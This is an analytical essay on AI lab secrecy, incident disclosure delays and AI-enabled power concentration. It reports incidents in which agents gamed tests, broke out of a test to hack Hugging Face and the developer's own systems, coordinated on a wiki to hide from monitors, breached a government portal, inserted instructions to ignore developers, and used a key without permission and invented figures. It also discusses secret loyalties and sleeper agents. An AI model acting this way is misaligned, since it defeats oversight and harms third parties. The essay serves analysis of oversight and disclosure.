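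A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he expects the arguments about AGI to involve less calculation and more speculation. The physicists were right, but they had a good theory of fusion. Kokotajlo notes that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI system will have after training. A small group working in private is more likely to make mistakes if it has no equations to check.

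Kokotajlo once thought openness was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcing a milestone would not speed them up much. He also expects China's government to learn of a secret milestone through spying, as Stalin learned of the atomic bomb, while the American public would not find out. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power. He had also assumed that the only alternative to silence was giving the model away, but a company can reveal what a model does without letting anyone copy it.

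His proposals take this middle ground, opening companies to more scrutiny without giving terrorists the model itself. Once a company's systems reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would publish the best results any of its internal systems had achieved. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, a document arguing that its work does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

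Kokotajlo estimates that all this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem, though extra reviewers add little if they share the same blind spots. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. One reader, commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, went further, arguing that power would end up with the developers or the American president regardless of what the public knew, because there is no working method for humanity as a whole to choose an AI system's goals. This is a serious objection to the claim that openness would prevent concentrated power, but a weaker one to the claim that it would improve safety, since outside researchers can find flaws in a safety case even if they have no say in the decisions.

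### How far ahead were internal systems in 2026?

OpenAI has since confirmed some of what Apollo could only suspect. In May and June 2026, it began training several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of them, Internal Model 1, was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested how well the model could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public systems have. In July, copies of the model broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Outsiders learned about Internal Model 1 from OpenAI's account of the attack.

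OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The company tested with weaker safeguards because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. But an alarm that only alerted staff would not necessarily have distorted the results.

Companies have been less secretive about their models' abilities than Kokotajlo expected. Anthropic did not hide what Claude Mythos Preview could do. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had used the same model's work to make a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians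 can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI says that some of the others could contain errors.

Companies have a reason to make these announcements because they impress customers and investors. The announcements do not disprove Kokotajlo's prediction, because it was about AGI and because nobody can count the abilities that companies have kept quiet about. His estimate of three to nine months remains a guess. GPT-4's six-month gap falls within that range, but the mathematics model's gap is known only to have been at least a month.

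The companies' own figures suggest that internal systems already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

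The companies report all these figures themselves. A company may want to look advanced to investors and harmless to regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the figures are too high or too low. Anthropic's increase is probably more reliable than the percentage for either month, as long as the company rated both months the same way. A generous definition of "led" would inflate both percentages but would not by itself produce a rise from 1% to 26%.

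### How long accidents stayed hidden

Companies were much slower to reveal accidents than achievements. Many of the accidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed internal file names and unpublished statistics, but the portal held no individual patient records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

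Other OpenAI agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

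Other developers had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. A brief bzh.life news item, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, dates the Gemini incident to May and describes it as the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April breach.

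On 16 September OpenAI published six further cases. In one from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source in its answer.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders were told | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file uploaded in order to cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
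| Anthropic: three organisations breached in tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google: three companies' systems entered in a test | May | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI: access key used without permission | 15 May | 16 September | 4 months |
| OpenAI: agents on the German wiki | About two months, including part of June | 5 September | Over 2 months |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California) | 10 September (Australian government) | 12 weeks |
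| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |

OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack fastest, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. In the wiki case, OpenAI made a statement only after Reuters and the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, had published the story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company did not immediately explain why it had waited.

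OpenAI appears most often in the table, but this doesn't prove that it was the most careless company. It found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late. The table probably understates the usual delay because it can't include incidents that are still undisclosed.

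### Unnoticed or withheld?

For four OpenAI accidents, enough dates are public to separate how long staff took to notice the problem from how long they then took to tell outsiders.

| Incident | Days before OpenAI noticed | Days from noticing to telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 2 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| Instructions inserted into summaries | 22 | 38 |
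| Access key used without permission | 10 | 114 |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but OpenAI did not warn the Australian agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases this timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI told ITPro and others that it had spent the intervening weeks "validating and investigating the facts".

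OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, where Australian staff found it a day and a half later. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office until 19 September. The documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so officials had their own reasons to control when the public found out. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company admitted to the inquiry that its initial responses "fell short".

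OpenAI had a good reason not to tell the public at once, because publicising an unrepaired weakness can help other attackers. That didn't justify delaying a private warning to the people who could repair it. With an earlier warning, they could have started repairs up to a month sooner.

The Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure to notice warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this behavior was and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. As with the A-12 aircraft, some insiders had the evidence before the people in charge understood it.

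OpenAI traced unusual activity to its own agents only after an alert on 19 July. By then the agents had spent six days attacking OpenAI's own networks as well, and had gained full control of a research cluster. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details the agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack.

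Part of Apollo's scenario had now happened, because an internal system had gained access to its developer's computers without anyone noticing for days. But OpenAI says the agents did this mostly to cheat on a test. Nothing in its account suggests that they were trying to gain lasting control of the company, as the system in Apollo's scenario does.

The most serious allegation of deliberate withholding concerns the wiki. Nolan reports that OpenAI employees told Reuters anonymously that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the claim about executives. The Nightingale Collective found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, and inferred that staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI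 has not said when it learned of the problem. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

OpenAI's delay in disclosing the two remaining cases looks more like habit than a cover-up. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into the summaries it used to continue its work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that one of these instructions was for the next copy of the model to ignore the developer's messages. In the other case, a model looking for revenue figures used an access key without permission, and invented the figures when it still could not get them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to report several cases together. Other developers therefore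 got the information late, just as they would have if OpenAI had been hiding it.

Companies may fail to notice accidents more often in future. Nolan reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If monitoring gets harder, a company that promises to report every accident within a day of discovering it could still leave outsiders unaware of one for months, because it might take that long to discover the accident itself.

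### What the companies published and paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave outsiders far more information than twentieth-century weapons programmes did after their accidents. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in a notice on 21 July, and later said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares the 37-page report by OpenAI with the 91-page report by METR and Redwood.

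METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI named looking up answers as a primary cause, but it also reported that many agents carried on for days after finding the correct answer because they reasoned that the scoring system would require more. The scoring system did not check for anything more. The two reports largely agree, which gives readers better reason to believe OpenAI.

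However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood had a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company, because it can refuse them access next time. He thought dozens of independent people should have had as much time and access as they needed.

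OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with the six further cases, promises more regular disclosure. Any employee can now report a case for investigation and ask for its publication. Senior safety staff still decide what to investigate, and OpenAI can change the framework at any time. But the reports already include detection rates for some faults. According to Mediafax, monitors detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. Another developer could look for the same fault in its own models and compare the rates.

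The companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI isolated Internal Model 1 and delayed its largest training runs. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic halted security tests by outsiders and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

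OpenAI's staff found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and the company shelved the model because of it. This is evidence that secretive organisations can correct their own mistakes. The decision also widened the gap between internal and public systems, since OpenAI still has the model. Keeping a model internal protects the public only if the company can control it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

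### Would earlier outside access have prevented any of it?

Outsiders would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An outside reviewer with the test results could have asked in June why the company kept running tasks that might be impossible, and why it did not use the alarms from its products. Neither question was hard to think of, and an OpenAI employee could have asked both. But an outsider would have needed access to internal records before the accident. Outsiders with access only to the model would probably have missed both problems, because the problems lay in how OpenAI ran the test.

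Earlier disclosure by other companies might also have helped. Anthropic's first accident happened in April and Google's in May, and both involved models that reached real organisations during tests. If OpenAI had known about them by June, it might have isolated its own tests better, assuming Anthropic and Google had noticed them by then. OpenAI discovered several of its six published cases, including the unauthorised use of the access key, on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Hugging Face could have used that information to prepare for attacks by AI agents, though nobody can say whether it would have.

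Wider access can also cause accidents. Every group that tests a model's hacking ability needs its own secure environment to run it in, and Anthropic's models breached other organisations because of badly set up tests. Ten thousand researchers with access to internal models, as Kokotajlo proposes, would find more faults, but their tests would need much tighter restrictions than OpenAI and Anthropic managed to impose on their own.

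In the wiki case, the researchers needed no special access. They reconstructed the agents' actions from the site's public edit history, but only after the event, when the wiki's moderators had already spent time deleting the agents' pages.

The Medicare breach would have been harder to prevent. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped this breach, because OpenAI had asked the agent to search the internet. Outside testers might have discovered that the model kept trying after a website had refused it, but OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing an enormous number of runs. A prompt warning in August could not have undone the June breach, but it would have given Australia a chance to repair the portal before someone more malicious found the same weakness.

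## Could a hidden lead let a few people take lasting power?

People could repair the damage from the accidents of 2026, but some researchers also worry that a few people could use AI systems that outsiders know little about to take power and keep it for good. Even if everyone survived, this could be an existential catastrophe, because the term also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

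A coup in one country would fall well short of that, since other countries would remain free and might help to overthrow the new regime. The loss would be existential only if it were drastic and nobody anywhere could ever reverse it. How drastic it was would depend on how the new rulers behaved. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, that even ten people in charge would be better than one, because they would have to compromise. He would also much prefer a ruler who let many ideologies develop to one who imposed his own vision on society.

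### What would make it permanent?

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. *What is lock in* describes a narrower definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, who builds on Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If an AGI is that agency and its values never change, those values are locked in. Another definition in the essay requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Two superpowers that could never defeat each other might meet this definition but not Riedel's.

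In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favour new values among the past sources of instability. They divide the problem of lasting stability into preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. A written constitution can preserve its founders' wishes for centuries, but later judges and officials decide what it means, and they may want something else. An AI system might carry out those wishes long after the founders die, because it doesn't age and its keepers can check each copy against the original.

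Preventing disruption is harder because it depends on everyone else. A regime that controlled a single state would still have foreign enemies. But the great powers might agree never to interfere with one another, and that treaty could become permanent. Davidson imagines an AI-enabled dictatorship that controls China indefinitely while the United States stays democratic. He calls this a permanent loss for the world, though it would be a much smaller loss than if the same dictatorship ruled everywhere.

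### How AI could replace the people rulers need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a few people might take power. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In October 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

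The authors consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can also control robots. They wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond existing technology. Since then, AI has probably come closest to this level in hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

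Such systems could give a leader a workforce that obeys one person or a small group above everything else, which the paper calls singular loyalty. Suppose a country expects a war and hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

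A takeover could happen in full public view. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), another interview, Davidson describes a president who openly insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Critics warn that he could stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way. He then ignores the courts and the legislature a little more each year, and sends drones to clear the streets when people protest. The plan is obvious, so the president doesn't need a secret lead or brilliant strategic advice. Davidson thinks such a robot army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it.

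A company's chief executive could also seek power through secret loyalties, by telling the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the army bought a system that was loyal to him. At present this would take so much technical work that some of the staff would probably notice, but there might be nobody to notice once AI systems had replaced the staff.

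Researchers at Anthropic have trained "sleeper agents", models that seem normal until a particular trigger makes them behave harmfully. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, standard safety training can fail to remove this behaviour. But a plot to take power would need much more than a sleeper agent, which has only a few preset responses. A secretly loyal system would have to serve its master in situations that nobody had foreseen.

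A technical lead matters most at this step because outside auditors would have weaker AI tools than the company they were inspecting. The company might also refuse to show them its training data, citing security or trade secrecy. If a hidden loyalty had an independent 30% chance of being exposed in each generation of AI systems, it would have only a 24% chance of surviving four generations. In practice, the chance of exposure might fall after the first generation, because Davidson and colleagues expect the compromised systems to help conceal the loyalty in their successors.

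The paper also warns about exclusive access to the strongest systems. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips (a common type of AI chip) by 2030. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and the company might use 40% of that capacity, which gives roughly 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. The higher figure exceeds the number of people on Earth, but the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

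A few executives or officials might reserve this workforce for themselves, perhaps claiming that wider access would be unsafe. Secrecy would help them because rivals and legislators cannot respond to an ability they don't know about. Even so, Davidson told AXRP that it is "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could take power through exclusive access alone. The most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on filling the government and the army with loyal systems. Without such systems, the leader would need something closer to science fiction, such as automated factories that quickly produced unbeatable drones.

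| Route to power | What has to stay hidden | Could it work in public? |
|---|---|---|
| A head of state commands a loyal robot army | Nothing | Yes |
| Military AI systems have a secret loyalty | The loyalty, until the systems act on it | No |
| Someone hacks the military's AI systems | The weakness and the plan to use it | No, the army would repair the weakness |
| A company or official builds a private robot army | The weapons, or the intention to build them | Only if nobody could stop it |
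| An elected leader gradually removes checks on his power | Nothing, though secret AI advice would help | Yes |
| Officers stage a conventional coup with AI help | The plot, as in earlier coups | No |

Some of these routes depend more on a secret plot than on secret technology. In the paper's example of a private army, a company automates its research and then all its other jobs, raises trillions of dollars, and builds huge numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones and attack key officials. The public would have known about the factories but not what he was prepared to do with them.

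### How likely is it?

Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but do not give a probability. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, thinking of the United States. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2%. Neither number comes from a model. His main reasons for the 10% figure are that he expects AI to improve quickly and thinks the American government has little interest in regulating AI companies and is doing badly at constraining the president.

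Davidson's 10% is a guess about the chance of a coup in just one country, the United States, over 30 years. If one American coup in ten led to permanent control of the world, his guess would imply a 1% existential risk from this source over that period. But nobody has a good basis for the one-in-ten figure, which could easily be a hundred times too high.

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of advanced AI, behind a takeover by AI systems themselves. He ranks them above terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases, partly because many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. He admits he has not thought about this comparison in depth.

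### Getting rich instead of staging a coup

A company might also become rich enough to take power without a coup. 80,000 Hours calls the extreme version "outgrowing the world". Suppose a company earned 1% of the world's income, which none does now, and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would match the rest of the world combined after about 20 years and have 99% of all income after about 40. If it doubled every year instead, it would need about 7 and 14 years. A lead of a few months would not be enough unless the lead grew, and nobody could hide a company of that size.

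Carvalho describes how great wealth could turn into political power. Governments eager for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries pass special laws that favour AI companies. The companies buy other industries, such as energy and transport, and become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to AI, much as workers can punish an employer by going on strike.

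He expects democracy to weaken for another reason. Throughout history, the rich have needed other people to work for them and defend them. If machines did both, the rich would have less reason to support public education or an income for people who had lost their jobs. People might also stop learning skills that machines had made worthless, causing human productivity to collapse. He thinks total output might shrink too, whereas most forecasts of this kind assume that automation brings enormous growth.

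Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. In the worst case, the elite sees no reason for everyone else to exist, and most people end up destitute or possibly dead. Secrecy plays little part in most of his argument, because only the growth of the companies' market power depends on whether rivals can catch up. Elites could stop needing workers, and workers could stop learning, even if a hundred companies published all their methods.

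The argument from dependence is weaker than it looks, because people who no longer work can still vote. That is partly why rich countries pay pensions. Elites couldn't safely abandon everyone else unless elections became much weaker. Davidson and colleagues compare AI revenue to oil revenue, which often makes governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens. But Norway remained democratic after it found oil, so well-established institutions can survive such revenue.

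80,000 Hours thinks that power grabs, economic forces and damage to public understanding are most dangerous in combination. A rich company can buy influence over politicians and the media, and citizens who cannot tell what is going on will struggle to oppose it. Secrecy contributes most to the loss of public understanding, but persuasive AI systems could also mislead people about things that are not secret. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three matters most.

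### The company that conquered India

Davidson told AXRP that coups by companies lack a close historical precedent. He mentioned an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country to protect its business. The East India Company, a British trading firm, went much further. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, fought the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against roughly 50,000. Clive had secretly persuaded Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, to hold back his troops, and put him on the throne after the victory. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. Within a century it controlled most of India, directly or through local princes.

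80,000 Hours also cites as a precedent Britain's early dominance in the Industrial Revolution, which helped build its empire. But Clive won at Plassey before British industry had taken off. The Company had well-drilled infantry, good field guns and the support of the Royal Navy, none of which was secret. Indian rulers bought similar guns and hired European officers to train their armies. The rockets of Mysore, a kingdom in southern India, were so good that the British copied them. Keeping his deal with Mir Jafar secret probably helped Clive more than any weapon did.

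The comparison with AI fails mainly because the Company needed local people. More than four in five of its soldiers were Indian, and many of those in the north mutinied in 1857. The British put down the revolt, but the government in London took over from the Company the following year. India became independent in 1947, 190 years after Plassey. Robots would not mutiny over pay or religion, so a ruler with a robot army might avoid the Company's greatest weakness. He might also answer to nobody, whereas the Company had to answer to Parliament.

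### What could stop a takeover?

Competition between AI companies would make a takeover harder. If several companies had similar systems, they could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and an army could buy from all of them so that no single company could disable it. Rivals are usually only months behind the leader. Davidson and colleagues accept that the risk would be much higher with a single leading project, but think it would remain serious with several. A small force may be enough to seize power, since a few battalions have staged successful coups when other forces did not intervene. Automated research might also turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

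Competition can even help to bring about concentration. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company automates AI research in 2029 and its competitors, including some in China, do the same within months. The US government is so afraid of China that it merges all the American projects under a secret council, and the leading company gets three of its nine seats. By 2035 the company's executives could seize full control, but they already get their way through the council's AI advisers. (Some people think that a single controlling power would be safer, because it would have nobody to race against.)

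A small group would also depend on chips, electricity and staff. Workers could walk out, and a government could cut the power to a data centre. Davidson expects robots to replace the workers eventually, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that AI is much better at coding than at controlling robots, so a company could automate its research long before it could run a power station without people. Anyone who tried to take over in the meantime would still need human workers. This dependence protects the public better against a company than against a government, which already has soldiers and police to keep the electricity on.

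Arms manufacturers have owned many fighter planes, but Davidson knows of no manufacturer that has used them to stage a coup. He attributes this to the fact that a manufacturer would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and that no single manufacturer makes everything an army uses. AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced the soldiers and one company's systems designed all the weapons. Until then, a company that attacked the government would face an army it did not control.

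Foreign governments are a bigger obstacle to world domination, and several have nuclear weapons. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with a large lead in AI might still dominate the others. It could prevent them from developing advanced AI, grow its economy much faster than theirs, or invent weapons that changed the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did. This is the most speculative part of their case, and a national coup cannot become an existential catastrophe without some such way of dominating other countries. Other governments would have good reason to act early if they knew what was planned, so secrecy could matter more here than in the coup itself.

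History gives little support to the idea that a regime could be permanent. Luke Kemp's dataset of collapsed states spans five thousand years, and many of those states must have seemed unshakeable to the people they ruled. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that AI could remove several of the usual causes of collapse, including the ruler's death. That may be true, but no such regime has existed, so there is no evidence about what new weaknesses it might have. A ruler who wanted his AI systems to carry on after his death would have to write instructions for situations he could not imagine, and the systems might interpret those instructions in ways he would have hated. He might also prefer AI advisers that always agreed with him, and then blunder because nobody corrected him.

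If the systems only appeared loyal, they might help him take power and later take it from him, which would end his regime without restoring anyone else's freedom.

AI could also make democracy more stable. Davidson thinks AI systems throughout the government and the army could refuse to help anyone seize power, so democracy would end only if most people wanted it to. Someone would have to set the systems up that way before a would-be dictator set them up differently.

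An elected government acting openly could probably take lasting power as effectively as a secret project, and in some ways more easily. A president already has legal authority, an army and millions of supporters, whereas a company's chief executive would have to acquire all three. Openness would let citizens see the danger earlier, but many of them might approve of the takeover, especially during a war. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no single person command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government could follow that rule without publishing anything about how the systems work.

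## When do openness and many developers raise the danger instead?

If an AI company with a secret lead published its code and research, its executives would find it much harder to get far ahead of everyone else and seize power. But rivals would catch up, so the company might not dare to stop for six months to repair a dangerous fault. Anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could also read what the company had published.

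In his paper on openness, Bostrom argues that publishing code and scientific ideas tightens the race between AI developers, which makes the control problem harder. That problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. But he thinks openness helps with the political problem, which is how to get the people in charge of such an AI to act for the common good, because it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself.

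### Why a close race is dangerous

Developers differ in their algorithms, chips and data. If they all have the same algorithms, the gaps between them shrink, and more of them can build something close to the best system. Bostrom supposes that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do that work and still come first, but a less careful rival may overtake one that is only two months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the best models anyone could download in early 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones, so a leading company that paused for six months could have lost its whole lead over them.

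Making a system safe may also make it worse at its job. A developer with a large lead could stay ahead, at least for a while, even if its safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but a developer in a close race could not. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one refuses to wait. If each had an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them waited would be 73% with three developers and 12% with twenty.

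But outside experts can look for faults in a published system. They can also make it more powerful, though Bostrom suspects that safety gains more, because people deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. Outsiders also tend to have less money at stake in the system's success. And rivals have less reason to hurry when they expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race.

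Openness may still leave power in a few hands. If everyone has the same code, whoever owns the most chips has the advantage, and that mostly means rich companies and governments. If chips are plentiful and the last missing piece is a clever idea, openness would make it more likely that a small group took control of the future, because a small team could add that idea to everyone else's published work. A team that had to make every discovery itself would need to be much larger.

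Bostrom wrote in 2017, when the big AI companies regularly published their latest research. He thought early openness might do little harm, because the ideas would spread anyway before they became dangerous. A developer could publish at first and stop later. However, a promise to share is worth little if the developer can withdraw it when sharing matters most. OpenAI made openness part of its public identity when it started, and now keeps many details of its best systems secret.

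### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rival teams would sacrifice to win a race to build AI. In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

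A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams with full enmity (e = 1) that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains εs/µ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

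s/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/2

µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. If µ is 2 or more, capability matters so much that both teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. It chooses s = x/2, again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team is careful because it expects to win anyway, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak.

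If both teams know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead lowers its safety to 0.3, because then even a rival that takes no precautions cannot overtake it. Two strong teams are now dangerous too, if they are close together. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with full enmity:

| Maximum capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
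|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In this table, more information never makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. But the result depends on how much the rivals mind losing. At half the enmity, with µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when both capabilities are public.

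More teams usually increase the danger. With µ = 2 and full enmity, two ignorant teams are perfectly safe, but five cause a disaster 60% of the time. But when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

A company can publish its test scores without its code, and only the scores count as information in this model. Sharing code would affect the risk mainly by making the teams more alike, which amounts to a lower µ. When capabilities are private, lowering µ from 4 to 1 raises the risk from 8% to 67%. The model therefore supports Bostrom's worry about open code more strongly than it supports hiding what a system can do.

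### What changes if the leader can be unlucky

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k1 and k2 are their scores, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

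The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

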